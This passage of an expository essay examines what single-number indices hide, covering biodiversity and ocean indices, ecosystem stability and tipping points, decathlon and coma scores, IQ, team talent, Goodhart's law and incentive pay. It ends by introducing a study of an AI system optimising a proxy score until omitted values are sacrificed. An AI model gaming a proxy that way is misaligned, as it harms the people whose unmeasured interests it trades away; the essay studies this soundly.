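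*The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, which sets out the compilers' case, adds that a species' numbers fall before it goes extinct. The index therefore responds much earlier than a list of surviving species, which would still include a species that had lost 95% of its animals and would not change until the last one died.

Newspapers around the world also report each edition of the Living Planet Index, which they would not do for a table of 35,803 trends. Governments use the index to help track the targets they agreed to under the UN's biodiversity convention. But a government can't use the single figure to decide where to send its rangers. Our World in Data gives the example of the black rhino, whose population has fallen by 96% in Tanzania but grown in Botswana. An average would hide both changes. WWF now publishes stories of recovery alongside the index, including one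 about wild tigers. ZSL reports that their numbers had grown by more than 70%, to about 5,700, by 2025.

### Ten goals for the ocean

The Living Planet Index averages only the growth of populations. The Ocean Health Index, which Benjamin Halpern and colleagues introduced in *An index to assess the health and benefits of the global ocean* (2012), combines ten goals as different as storing carbon and attracting tourists. Each goal gets a score from 0 to 100. Half of the score reflects how close the goal is to a target today, and half is an estimate of how close it will be in a few years, based on the recent trend, pressures such as pollution, and protective measures such as fishing rules. The overall score is the average of the ten goal scores.

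In the first assessment, the waters off the world's coasts scored 60 out of 100:

| Goal | Score |
|---|---|
| Opportunities for small-scale fishing | 87 |
| Biodiversity | 83 |
| Clean waters | 78 |
| Carbon storage | 75 |
| Coastal livelihoods and economies | 75 |
| Coastal protection | 73 |
| Sense of place | 55 |
| Natural products, such as shells and seaweed | 40 |
| Food provision | 24 |
| Tourism and recreation | 10 |
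| **Average** | **60** |

No goal's score is within four points of the average of 60. The goals have equal weight, so if food provision fell from 24 to 0, the overall score would drop only to 57.6, and a rise in the tourism score from 10 to 34 would bring it back to 60. But a hotel's income doesn't feed a fishing community elsewhere on the coast that has lost its catch. The geometric mean of the actual scores is 51.

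Recent editions put the global score at around 70, about ten points higher than in 2012. The increase comes from changes the compilers have made to their data and to the formulas for several goals, not from a healthier ocean. When they recalculate past years with the new methods, the score changes little from one year to the next. The formulas for individual goals can also be controversial. Trevor Branch and two colleagues argued in *Is the ocean food provision index biased?* (2013) that the original method scored fisheries too low.

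The goals also affect one another. Mangrove forests store carbon, shelter young fish and protect the coast from storms, so clearing them can lower several scores at once. Heavier fishing may increase the food supply this year but reduce biodiversity later. Halpern and his colleagues include some of these effects by treating fishing as a pressure on other goals. They also publish all ten scores. The total is most useful as an introduction to these scores, which can show a minister that food or tourism is the weak point.

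### What a count of species leaves out

Ecologists often use a simpler measure, the number of species in a place, which ignores how common each species is. A meadow with 25 plants of each of four species has the same count as a meadow with 97 plants of one species and one plant of each of three others, though the second meadow could lose a species if an animal ate a single plant.

The count also doesn't show which species are present. In *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss* (2014), Maria Dornelas and colleagues analysed 100 long-term records of local communities. The number of species showed no consistent decline, but new arrivals had replaced many of the old species. A count stays the same when a widespread weed replaces a rare orchid. Some absences may be temporary, like those of the outcompeted species in Tikhonov and Monasson's model, but a count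 can't show that either.

Species also differ in how much others depend on them. In the 1960s, the ecologist Robert Paine removed a predatory starfish from a stretch of rocky shore on the Pacific coast of the United States. The starfish had been eating mussels. Without it, the mussels crowded out other species, and Paine reported in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (1966) that the community he was following shrank from 15 species to eight. A species count would have given the starfish a value of one, the same as any limpet. The starfish was important because it ate mussels, which competed with other species for space on the rock.

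### How many interactions a community can bear

Many ecologists of Paine's time believed that more species and more links between them made an ecosystem more stable. Robert May, who had trained as a physicist, tested this idea mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). His model describes a community in balance that suffers a small disturbance:

1. There are *S* species. On its own, each would return to its normal numbers at a rate of 1, in some unit of time.
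2. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, the *connectance*.
3. The size and direction of each effect are random. The effects average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the *interaction strength*.

May found that when *S* is large, the community almost certainly recovers if

σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each species receives about *SC* effects from the others, each typically of size σ. Some push it up and others push it down, so their sum has a typical size of σ√(*SC*), like a person's distance from the starting point after *SC* random steps of length σ. If this sum is weaker than the species' own tendency to return to normal, the disturbance fades. This is the intuition behind May's result, which comes from random matrix theory.

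With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, about ten other species affect each species, and √(*SC*) is 3.16. Multiplying this by an interaction strength of 0.30 gives 0.95, so the community is stable, while a strength of 0.35 gives 1.11, which makes it unstable. Both communities could contain the same species in the same numbers before the disturbance, so a survey of those numbers, or an index based on them, would not show which community would recover.

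May's σ√(*SC*) is also a single number, and within the model it answers the question very well. Like the structure function of a machine, it takes the links into account. But measuring those links is far harder than counting animals.

The result also depends on the assumption that links are random. In nature they often come in matching pairs. If hawks reduce the number of mice, then mice increase the number of hawks. Two species are enough to show why this matters. Let *x* and *y* be their distances from their normal numbers, and let *a* and *b* be the effects they have on each other:

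rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *ay*
rate of change of *y* = −*y* + *bx*

A disturbance fades if *ab*, the product of the two species' effects on each other, is less than 1. For a predator and its prey, *a* and *b* have opposite signs, so *ab* is negative and the two always recover, however strongly they interact. For two competitors, both effects are negative, so *ab* is positive. If each effect is −1.2, *ab* is 1.44, and a small lead for one species keeps growing.

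Stefano Allesina and Si Tang extended this reasoning to large communities in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012). If the strengths follow a bell curve, the limits are:

| Type of link | Limit on σ√(*SC*) | Greatest strength with 100 species and *C* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 0.32 |
| Predator and prey | 2.75 | 0.87 |
| Mixture of competition and mutual benefit | 0.61 | 0.19 |

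The community with a strength of 0.35 is unstable with random links but comfortably stable if all its links are between predators and prey. The community with a strength of 0.30 becomes unstable if its species instead compete with or help one another.

In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (2016), Claire Jacquet and colleagues looked for May's pattern in 116 real food webs. They found no relationship between stability and the number of species, connectance or variation in interaction strength. Real food webs evidently have non-random patterns that offset the effect May described. The researchers estimated interaction strengths from models of who eats how much of what, not from direct experiments, so the stability of the webs is also an estimate. May's condition is most useful as a reference point, because a large community that persists despite strong interactions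 probably has links that are far from random.

### A lake that turns from clear to murky

May's condition applies only to small disturbances. An ecosystem that recovers from all of these may still collapse after a large one, or as conditions slowly worsen. A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a small further change moves a system into a different state, where its own feedbacks keep it.

The standard example of a tipping point is a shallow lake. Plants on the bottom keep the water clear by holding down the mud and sheltering small animals that eat algae. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds the algae, which cloud the water. If the water becomes too cloudy for light to reach the bottom, the plants die. Waves then stir up the mud, which releases more phosphorus, and the algae multiply further.

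In a simple model of a lake, half of the phosphorus in the water washes out each year, and streams bring in a fixed amount. If the water holds more than 8 tonnes of phosphorus, the plants die and the mud adds another 3 tonnes a year. A clear lake therefore settles at twice the yearly input from streams, and a murky one at twice that input plus 6 tonnes.

| Yearly input | Phosphorus in a clear lake | Phosphorus in a murky lake |
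|---|---|---|
| 0.9 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes | murky state can't last |
| 2 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 3 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| 3.9 tonnes | 7.8 tonnes | 13.8 tonnes |
| 4.1 tonnes | clear state can't last | 14.2 tonnes |

A lake that starts clear stays clear as the input rises to 3.9 tonnes. At 4.1 tonnes it turns murky, and its phosphorus almost doubles. Returning to 3.9 tonnes doesn't clear it, because a murky lake stays murky until the input drops below 1 tonne. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. Between 1 and 4 tonnes, the input alone doesn't determine the state of the lake.

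The lake also becomes more fragile long before it looks different. If a storm washes in 3 extra tonnes of phosphorus when the yearly input is 2, the lake's total rises from 4 to 7 tonnes and then falls back. If the same storm comes when the yearly input is 3, the total rises from 6 to 9 tonnes, the plants die and the lake stays murky. In both cases, the water is clear and the plants are healthy the day before the storm.

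Some lakes have behaved this way. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its plants in the late 1960s, and they returned only after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared. But such lakes may be less typical than textbooks suggest. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a* (2023), Thomas Davidson and colleagues examined records from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no evidence that the lakes fell into two stable states at the same nutrient level. Many lakes seem to get murkier gradually as nutrients increase, and for those an ordinary trend line is a reasonable guide.

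### How well early-warning statistics work

Ecologists have looked for signs that a tipping point is near. In many models, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches the threshold, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. To see how this would appear in data, suppose that a fraction λ of this year's deviation from normal remains next year, and that the weather adds random noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between one year and the next is then λ, and the variance of the deviations is

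1 / (1 − λ²)

If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3. Researchers therefore watch for swings that grow larger and last longer.

The simple lake model would give no such warning. Half of any small disturbance remains after a year, whether the input is 2 tonnes or 3.9, because the plants die all at once at the threshold. Recovery slows when the feedback builds up gradually. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (2010) that more realistic models can also shift without the usual signals.

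The signals have worked in several experiments. John Drake and Blaine Griffen slowly reduced the food of water fleas in laboratory tanks, and the signals appeared about eight generations before the populations reached the tipping point (*Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, 2010). Lei Dai and colleagues found similar signals in yeast populations before they collapsed (*Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse*, 2012).

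*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test of the method on an entire lake. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to the lake, which was full of smaller fish, and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the algae more than a year before the bass had fully taken over the food web. Michael Pace and colleagues later fertilised a lake until they detected warning signals in the statistics, and then stopped. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017) reports that the algal bloom subsided.

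In all these cases, the researchers knew what was pushing the system towards a threshold and took measurements very often. Ordinary monitoring rarely has either advantage. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals on plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes looked like the tipping points the theory describes, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, while a recent machine-learning method did poorly. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data, for example how they removed seasonal patterns.

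Some apparent successes may come from the way researchers choose their cases. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations whose conditions never got worse, and some collapsed by chance (*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, 2012). The records that ended in collapse often contained the supposed warning signs. A researcher who studies only famous collapses will therefore find too many warnings. To know how reliable a signal is, researchers also need to count its false alarms in systems that didn't collapse.

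Averaging makes the signals harder to detect. If ten lakes fluctuate independently and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in one of them, the variance in that lake roughly quadruples. The variance of the ten-lake average rises by only 29%, which could easily happen by chance. A regional score is therefore a poor way to detect that one lake is approaching collapse. When managers already know the cause, such as phosphorus, they will usually learn more by measuring it and the lake's plants directly.

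## Human-performance scores and the people behind equal totals

The decathlon title goes by rule to whoever has the most points, so a decathlete's total can't be wrong about who won. Most other scores for people, including coma scores and IQ, are more like an ecosystem index, which can be wrong because people read it as evidence about something else, such as how much wildlife is left.

### Scoring a decathlon

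The decathlon is a two-day athletics contest of four races, three jumps and three throws. Officials convert each result into points and add up the ten scores. For races, the formula is

points = *a* × (*b* − time)^*c*

and for jumps and throws it is

points = *a* × (distance − *b*)^*c*

The constant *b* is the result that earns no points, while *a* and *c* control how quickly points rise from there. Times are in seconds, jumps in centimetres and throws in metres, and officials round points down to whole numbers. The constants come from the scoring tables of the IAAF (2001), the sport's governing body, now called World Athletics. World Athletics (2025) updated its separate tables for comparing single events but left the decathlon system unchanged.

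At that year's world championships in Tokyo, Leo Neugebauer of Germany beat Ayden Owens-Delerme of Puerto Rico by 20 points. Track & Field News' *World Champs Men's Decathlon* calls it the closest finish in the championships' history.

| Event | *a* | *b* | *c* | Neugebauer | Owens-Delerme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 25.4347 | 18 | 1.81 | 906 | 1,020 |
| Long jump | 0.14354 | 220 | 1.40 | 965 | 891 |
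| Shot put | 51.39 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 894 | 824 |
| High jump | 0.8465 | 75 | 1.42 | 794 | 767 |
| 400 metres | 1.53775 | 82 | 1.81 | 896 | 985 |
| 110 metres hurdles | 5.74352 | 28.5 | 1.92 | 874 | 1,020 |
| Discus | 12.91 | 4 | 1.10 | 999 | 790 |
| Pole vault | 0.2797 | 100 | 1.35 | 941 | 941 |
| Javelin | 10.14 | 7 | 1.08 | 803 | 720 |
| 1500 metres | 0.03768 | 480 | 1.85 | 732 | 826 |
| **Total** | | | | **8,804** | **8,784** |

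World Athletics' *Decathlon Summary After 9 Events* (2025) lists the points for the first nine events. The points for the 1500 metres were calculated by subtracting those nine-event totals from the final totals in World Athletics' *Neugebauer makes late charge to win decathlon in Tokyo* (2025).

Owens-Delerme ran the 100 metres in 10.31 seconds and earned 1,020 points, while Neugebauer ran it in 10.80 seconds and earned 906. In the discus, Neugebauer threw 56.15 metres for 999 points, and Owens-Delerme threw 46.12 metres for 790. Over the whole contest, Owens-Delerme scored 443 points more in the races, and Neugebauer scored 362 more in the throws and 101 more in the jumps.

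The tables set how much farther a decathlete must throw to make up for time lost in running. Near 10.4 seconds in the 100 metres, a tenth of a second is worth 24 points, and near 50 metres in the discus, a metre is worth 21, so a little over a metre in the discus makes up for a lost tenth in the sprint. The rate changes with ability because *c* is greater than one. For someone who runs the 100 metres in 14 seconds, a tenth is worth only about 14 points.

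The 1962 scoring tables would have produced a different champion. From 1962 to 1984, points in races rose in step with average speed, and points in jumps and throws rose with the square root of the distance, so each extra metre earned less than the one before. The IAAF dropped this method partly because it gave athletes little reason to keep improving in the field events. Applying it to the marks listed in Decathlon 2000's *World Championships Tokyo 2025* (2026), with the results that earned 0 and 1,000 points in the 1962 tables, makes Owens-Delerme the winner by about 60 points. NRICH's *Decathlon*, a mathematics lesson for schools, also points out that the tables are a human choice and that a different choice might give different medallists. Athletes train for the tables in use, however, so nobody knows what the two men would have done under the old ones.

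*International scoring tables overdue* (2004) reports that many top German coaches thought the tables gave too few points for the throws and the 1500 metres. Even if they were right, they couldn't say that the wrong person won in Tokyo. Sebastian Coe, the IAAF's president, made this distinction in his foreword to the 2016 reprint, writing that the tables can never be a definitive measure of performance but do rank athletes consistently.

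When two athletes have the same total, the one who outscored the other in more events places higher. In Tokyo that would have been Neugebauer, by five events to four. This is Condorcet's majority rule, and officials don't use it when three or more athletes tie, presumably because the result could be circular.

### Equal coma scores, unequal risks

Doctors also add up points for patients with head injuries, but they use the total to judge how severe the injury is and to predict who will survive. They can later check that prediction against whether the patient survived.

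Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett, two neurosurgeons, introduced the Glasgow Coma Scale in 1974. A doctor or paramedic scores the patient's eyes, speech and movement separately. *Evaluation of nurse-led early graded rehabilitation*, a study of comatose patients in intensive care, gives the levels:

| Points | Eyes | Speech | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | obeys commands |
| 5 | | clear conversation | locates the source of pain |
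| 4 | open on their own | confused | pulls away from pain |
| 3 | open when spoken to | single words | bends limbs abnormally |
| 2 | open in response to pain | sounds only | straightens limbs abnormally |
| 1 | stay closed | none | none |

The Glasgow Coma Scale total runs from 3 to 15. Movement can add up to five points above the minimum, speech four and the eyes three, so components with more levels carry more weight. The 120 possible combinations (4 × 5 × 6) produce only 13 totals, so most totals cover several kinds of patient.

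*Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score* (2003) tested how much this matters, using the records of 204,181 injured patients in the United States. Three combinations give a total of 4:

| Eyes | Speech | Movement | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 48% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 19% |

The patients with the extra point for movement were the most likely to die. Abnormal straightening of the limbs is often a sign of severe damage to the brain stem. A patient who opens their eyes but doesn't move may be still for another reason, such as a spinal cord injury or a paralysing drug.

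The same Glasgow Coma Scale total can also cover different states of consciousness. An abstract from MSKTC, an American centre that summarises research on brain injuries, gives the usual cut-offs as 3 to 8 points for a severe injury, 9 to 12 for a moderate one and 13 to 15 for a mild one. Suppose a patient obeys commands but has swollen eyes and a breathing tube, and a nurse enters 1 for both eyes and speech, which makes the total 8. Another patient whose eyes are open, who makes only sounds and whose limbs straighten abnormally also scores 8. The first patient is conscious, but the second may not be. To avoid this confusion, hospital staff are supposed to mark the speech score with a T when the patient has a tube.

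Even the full profile of component scores leaves out information relevant to survival. In national data from *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores*, 71.5% of patients with the lowest score on all three components died if their worst injury was to the abdomen, compared with 56.7% if it was to a limb. The study also tested whether the scale's points are evenly spaced, and concluded that the total can separate patients into only about three broad groups.

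If the total loses information, a single component might work better. In the 2003 study, a randomly chosen survivor had a higher total than a randomly chosen patient who died 89% of the time, and a higher movement score 87% of the time, counting ties as half. The study's title still calls the movement score the better predictor, because it rose more evenly with the chance of survival. Chou, Totten and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Utility of the Total Glasgow Coma Scale Versus the Motor Component*, pooled the studies on the question and found the total slightly better at predicting death in hospital, by about one and a half percentage points on the same measure. *Glasgow Coma Scale Motor Component (“Patient Does Not Follow Commands”)*, an analysis of 393,877 records, replaced the scale with the question of whether the patient follows commands and found that it did about as well as the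 total.

Other datasets suggest that other components matter more. *Association of Japan Coma Scale score on hospital arrival with in-hospital mortality* reports that, in a Japanese registry, one point on the eye score changed the odds of death more than one point on the verbal or movement score. This comparison favours the eye score, because one point is a third of the eye scale but only a fifth of the movement scale. It is probably best to keep all three scores, since models that use them separately predict outcomes better than the total does.

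Clinicians still use the total because it ranks risk well enough for many decisions. *Ambulance patients with altered level of consciousness*, a Danish study, reports how many patients died within 30 days:

| Total on first measurement | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.8% |
| 4–8 | 32.0% |
| 9–13 | 20.6% |
| 14 | 10.2% |

A paramedic who has to choose a hospital within minutes needs a rough ranking more than a way to distinguish between two patients who both score 4. The total is also easy to pass on by radio, and the formulas that hospitals use to compare their death rates often require it. But reporting the components too takes a few seconds, and the scale's inventors were already warning in 1978 that the total alone loses important information.

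### Why mental abilities rise and fall together

A coma score combines signs that don't always vary together. A single number is easier to justify for intelligence tests, because scores on their components tend to rise and fall together. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that the scores on all his tests correlated positively (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*). People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at completing patterns and remembering digits. Psychologists call this the *positive manifold*, and it is one of the most reliable findings in their field.

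Because the correlations are all positive, a single common factor, which psychologists call *g*, can summarise much of the variation. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. An IQ score combines several tests and approximates *g* well. It has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Researchers use the same methods to find common factors in AI models' benchmark scores.

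There are at least three explanations for why people's test scores correlate. They can all be made to fit the same small example, in which vocabulary, reasoning and memory scores correlate at 0.5 with one another.

*One underlying ability.* In Spearman's theory, everyone has some amount of general ability, which affects every test. If all scores have a standard deviation of 1, the model is

score = λ*g* + everything specific to that test

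and the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. With a λ of 0.71 for each test, the correlation is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and *g* accounts for half of the variance.

Godfrey Thomson, a rival of Spearman's, thought the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that each test draws on some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests then share about 250, so their correlation is about 250/500 = 0.5, even though no bond affects every test.

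*Abilities that strengthen each other.* Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowing their equations from ecologists who study species that benefit one another. A child who knows more words can follow more arguments, and a child who reasons well can guess the meaning of more words. In a simple version of the model, each ability has its own limit, set by genes and circumstances, and growth in the other abilities raises the level it finally reaches:

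final level = own limit + 0.2 × (sum of the other two final levels)

Solving the three equations gives

vocabulary = (4 × its own limit + reasoning's limit + memory's limit) / 3.6

and the same pattern for the other two. Suppose the three limits are completely independent and equally variable. Leaving out the 3.6, which cancels, each ability has a variance of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, and any two have a covariance of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The correlation is 9/18 = 0.5.

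All three accounts produce the same table of correlations, so no analysis of that table can show which is correct. Under each, a factor analysis would find a *g* that accounts for half of the variance. In Spearman's account, *g* corresponds to a single thing in people's heads. In the other two, it results from how the tests or abilities are connected, much as share prices can have a common factor without a single cause moving them all.

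### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ on what happens when someone changes one ability. In the mutualism example, raising the limit on vocabulary by 3.6 points raises vocabulary itself by 4 points and reasoning and memory by 1 point each. In Spearman's account, a lesson that improves only the skill specific to vocabulary does not affect scores on the other tests. Thomson's account predicts gains on other tests only if the lesson improves bonds they share with the vocabulary test.

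*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* looked for such effects in a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a *g* model or *investment theory*, which holds that people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. This is evidence for mutualism, but the researchers only observed the changes, so they may have had another cause. A good school, for example, might have attracted pupils with large vocabularies and then taught them to reason.

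Training experiments avoid that problem but are less encouraging for mutualism. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed attempts to train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They found that people improved at similar memory tasks but showed no convincing gains in reasoning or other abilities less closely related to the training (*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, 2016). A defender of mutualism can reply that a few weeks of practice may teach people to do the tasks without improving the underlying ability, and that effects that build up over a childhood may be too small to detect in a month.

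*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that, after a century of research, psychologists don't agree on where *g* comes from, how it works in the brain or how it develops. The *g* theory describes differences between people well but explains little about how any one mind works.

Critics of sampling theory, particularly Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with *g*, though under the theory a narrow test should use few bonds. They also noted that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, though the tasks are so similar, and that brain damage can impair one ability while sparing the rest.

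Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) offers a partial answer. It proposes a newer kind of sampling theory, in which some elements are more common than others. Many tests use the same few processes for controlling attention, and a weakness in one of these limits the result however good the others are. Even a narrow test could therefore correlate strongly with *g* if it demands a lot of attention.

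*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* allows that all three explanations may be partly right. That seems likely, because genes that affect the whole brain, shared processes and mutual help between skills can operate together. The evidence that the correlations exist is stronger than the evidence on how much each mechanism contributes.

### What an IQ score can predict

People can use the score for prediction without settling this dispute, because prediction requires only a stable correlation. For *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children. The common factor in the children's test scores at 11 correlated at 0.81 with the common factor in their exam results at 16, and accounted for about two-thirds of its variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists job performance, income,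 health and length of life among the other outcomes that *g* predicts.

General ability predicts performance at work much less well than performance at school. Paul Sackett and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), put its correlation with job performance at about 0.31, which means it explains about 10% of the variance. That is useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but it leaves most of the differences between workers unexplained.

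The score also hides large differences between a person's abilities. If two tests on the IQ scale have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between a person's two results has a standard deviation of 15 points, so almost one person in three would score at least 15 points higher on one test than on the other. A child with 115 for vocabulary and 85 for reasoning has the same average as a child with 100 for both, but a teacher would plan different lessons for them. The teacher would also care which explanation is right, because under mutualism help with one ability should eventually improve the others.

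### Whether talent adds up in a team

Swaab, Schaerer and colleagues argued in *The too-much-talent effect* (2014) that how well the sum of members' individual scores predicts a team's results depends on how much the members rely on one another. They expected stars to compete for status, citing Muir's experiment, in which aggressive hens competed in their cages. They predicted that too many stars would harm a football or basketball team, whose players have to coordinate, but not a baseball team, where a batter faces the pitcher alone.

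Most people expect no such limit. When Swaab and his colleagues asked volunteers to pick a football team, the volunteers chose almost ten stars for the eleven positions.

The researchers then compared teams' results with their share of top players. In football, they counted the members of each national squad who played for one of the world's richest clubs, and used ranking points from the qualifying periods for the 2010 and 2014 World Cups. In the two American leagues, they used ten seasons of results and counted as top talent the third of players who had contributed most to their teams' wins. For each sport they fitted a curve of the form

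performance = constant + *p* × talent + *q* × talent²

If *q* is negative, the curve bends downwards and reaches its peak where talent equals −*p*/(2*q*). Without adjustments for squad size and other factors, the results were:

| Sport | *p* | *q* | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 5.95 | −4.98 | 60% top players |
| Basketball | 1.47 | −1.45 | 51% |
| Baseball | 0.76 | −0.49 | 78% |

Performance fell beyond the peak in football and basketball, but not in the observed data for baseball. Basketball teams with too many stars also did worse on a measure of coordination that combined assists, defensive rebounds and shooting percentage. Shooting percentage is a doubtful sign of teamwork, because good players make more of their shots anyway.

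The downward part of the curves is based on few teams. In football, the average squad had 7% top players, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a squad with more than 60% top players was extremely unusual. A curve of this form also has to turn down somewhere if it bends at all. Suppose basketball teams with one, two and three stars win 30, 45 and 50 games. The only such curve through these points predicts 45 wins for a team with four stars and 30 for a team with five, even if no team has ever had more than three.

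In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) tested the basketball result with a method that doesn't have this problem. They split the teams into a less talented and a more talented group and fitted a separate straight line to each. If too much talent does harm, the line for the more talented group should slope downwards. In the original ten seasons it was flat. Only 27 of the 297 team results lay beyond the peak of the curve, so they repeated the test on 64 seasons and 1,417 results. In this larger set that line rose, and a curve that keeps rising but flattens out fitted better than one that turns down.

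I find the reanalysis more convincing on basketball. It used almost five times as much data, and its results held with other measures of skill and other definitions of a top player. It didn't cover football, and it doesn't contradict Muir, whose hens did injure one another.

Even so, individual scores don't add up in basketball. Gula and his colleagues agree with the original study that each additional star helps less than the one before. That is an interaction, though rivalry needn't be the cause. Players share one ball, and only five can be on the court at once, so a sixth star spends much of the game on the bench.

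Baseball teams perform more like the sum of their players than basketball teams do. The correlation between a team's share of top players and its results was 0.72 in baseball and 0.35 in basketball. Part of this gap comes from the baseball measure, wins above replacement, which statisticians designed so that players' figures add up roughly to the team's wins.

A basketball coach who wants to know how well two stars combine has to look at the team's results with and without each of them. Suppose the team loses by one point on average when neither plays, wins by two when only the first plays, and wins by three when only the second plays. If their contributions added up, the team would win by six with both on the court. If it wins by four, the interaction reduces the margin by two points a game, but the coach should still play them together.

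## What happens when selection follows the score

A basketball coach can read players' individual statistics and ignore them. But if the club hires and pays players by those statistics, players have a reason to raise them, even at the expense of things the statistics leave out. An omission that does little harm when the statistics are only reported can do a lot of damage when they determine hiring and pay.

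Suppose a headteacher ranks two teachers by how much their pupils gain in a reading test, and nobody measures how well the pupils write. The stronger teacher's pupils gain 12 points in both reading and writing, and the weaker teacher's pupils gain 8 in both, so the reading test ranks the teachers correctly. Then the headteacher starts paying a bonus for reading results. The weaker teacher stops teaching writing, and her pupils gain 16 points in reading and none in writing. The stronger teacher changes nothing and drops to second place. The test measures reading as accurately as before, but reading results no longer indicate how well someone teaches writing.

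Selection can have this effect even if nobody responds to it on purpose. For example, a farmer who breeds from the best layer in a shared cage may end up with hens that injure one another.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply because past data showed fairly steady relationships between money and the rest of the economy. These relationships then broke down. In an account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart writes that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets, though the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74 might have weakened the relationships anyway. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

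People usually quote Goodhart's law as "a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target", but Goodhart's own wording describes only a tendency. Explaining when a measure fails, and how badly, requires a model of how people respond to the target, and neither version includes one.

### Paying for the task one can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when only some can be measured. One of their main examples is the dispute over paying teachers by test results. In their model, more effort on one task can make it harder for the worker to put effort into the others. When that happens, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest.

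If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, and the worker would do some of both without a bonus, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × *s*

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The last term, *s*, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

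For example, an hour of reading practice might be worth €10 and an hour of writing lessons €12. If a teacher gives up half an hour of writing for each extra hour of reading, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = €4 an hour. If she gives up a whole hour, the formula gives −€2, so any bonus would do more harm than good, even though reading practice is valuable and the test measures it perfectly. But if reading practice makes writing easier to teach, *s* is negative and the bonus should be more than €10. The case against paying by results therefore depends on whether the tasks compete for the teacher's time.

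Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, a builder who renovates a home. Suppose he is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between working carefully and finishing on time. The owner can measure only the finishing date, and a job done without care is worthless. If the value of a day's work is the geometric mean of the hours spent on each task, an even split gives 4. The builder will split his time evenly if the owner asks and pays a fixed wage, but if the owner adds any bonus for speed, however small, he spends all his time on speed and the value drops to 0. A builder who takes pride in careful work wouldn't switch so completely.

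Employers can avoid some of the problem by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should get the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest. They also use their model to explain a pattern in fast food. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who ran their own restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, so strong rewards for current sales are less dangerous. Other theories might also explain the pattern.

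### Optimising a score that leaves something out

Workers get tired, and a bonus moves only so much of their effort. A machine can go on raising a score until it reaches the maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what this does to everything the score omits. Their model has four parts:

1. The world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is better.
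2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, raising one attribute means lowering another.
3. The score is a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.
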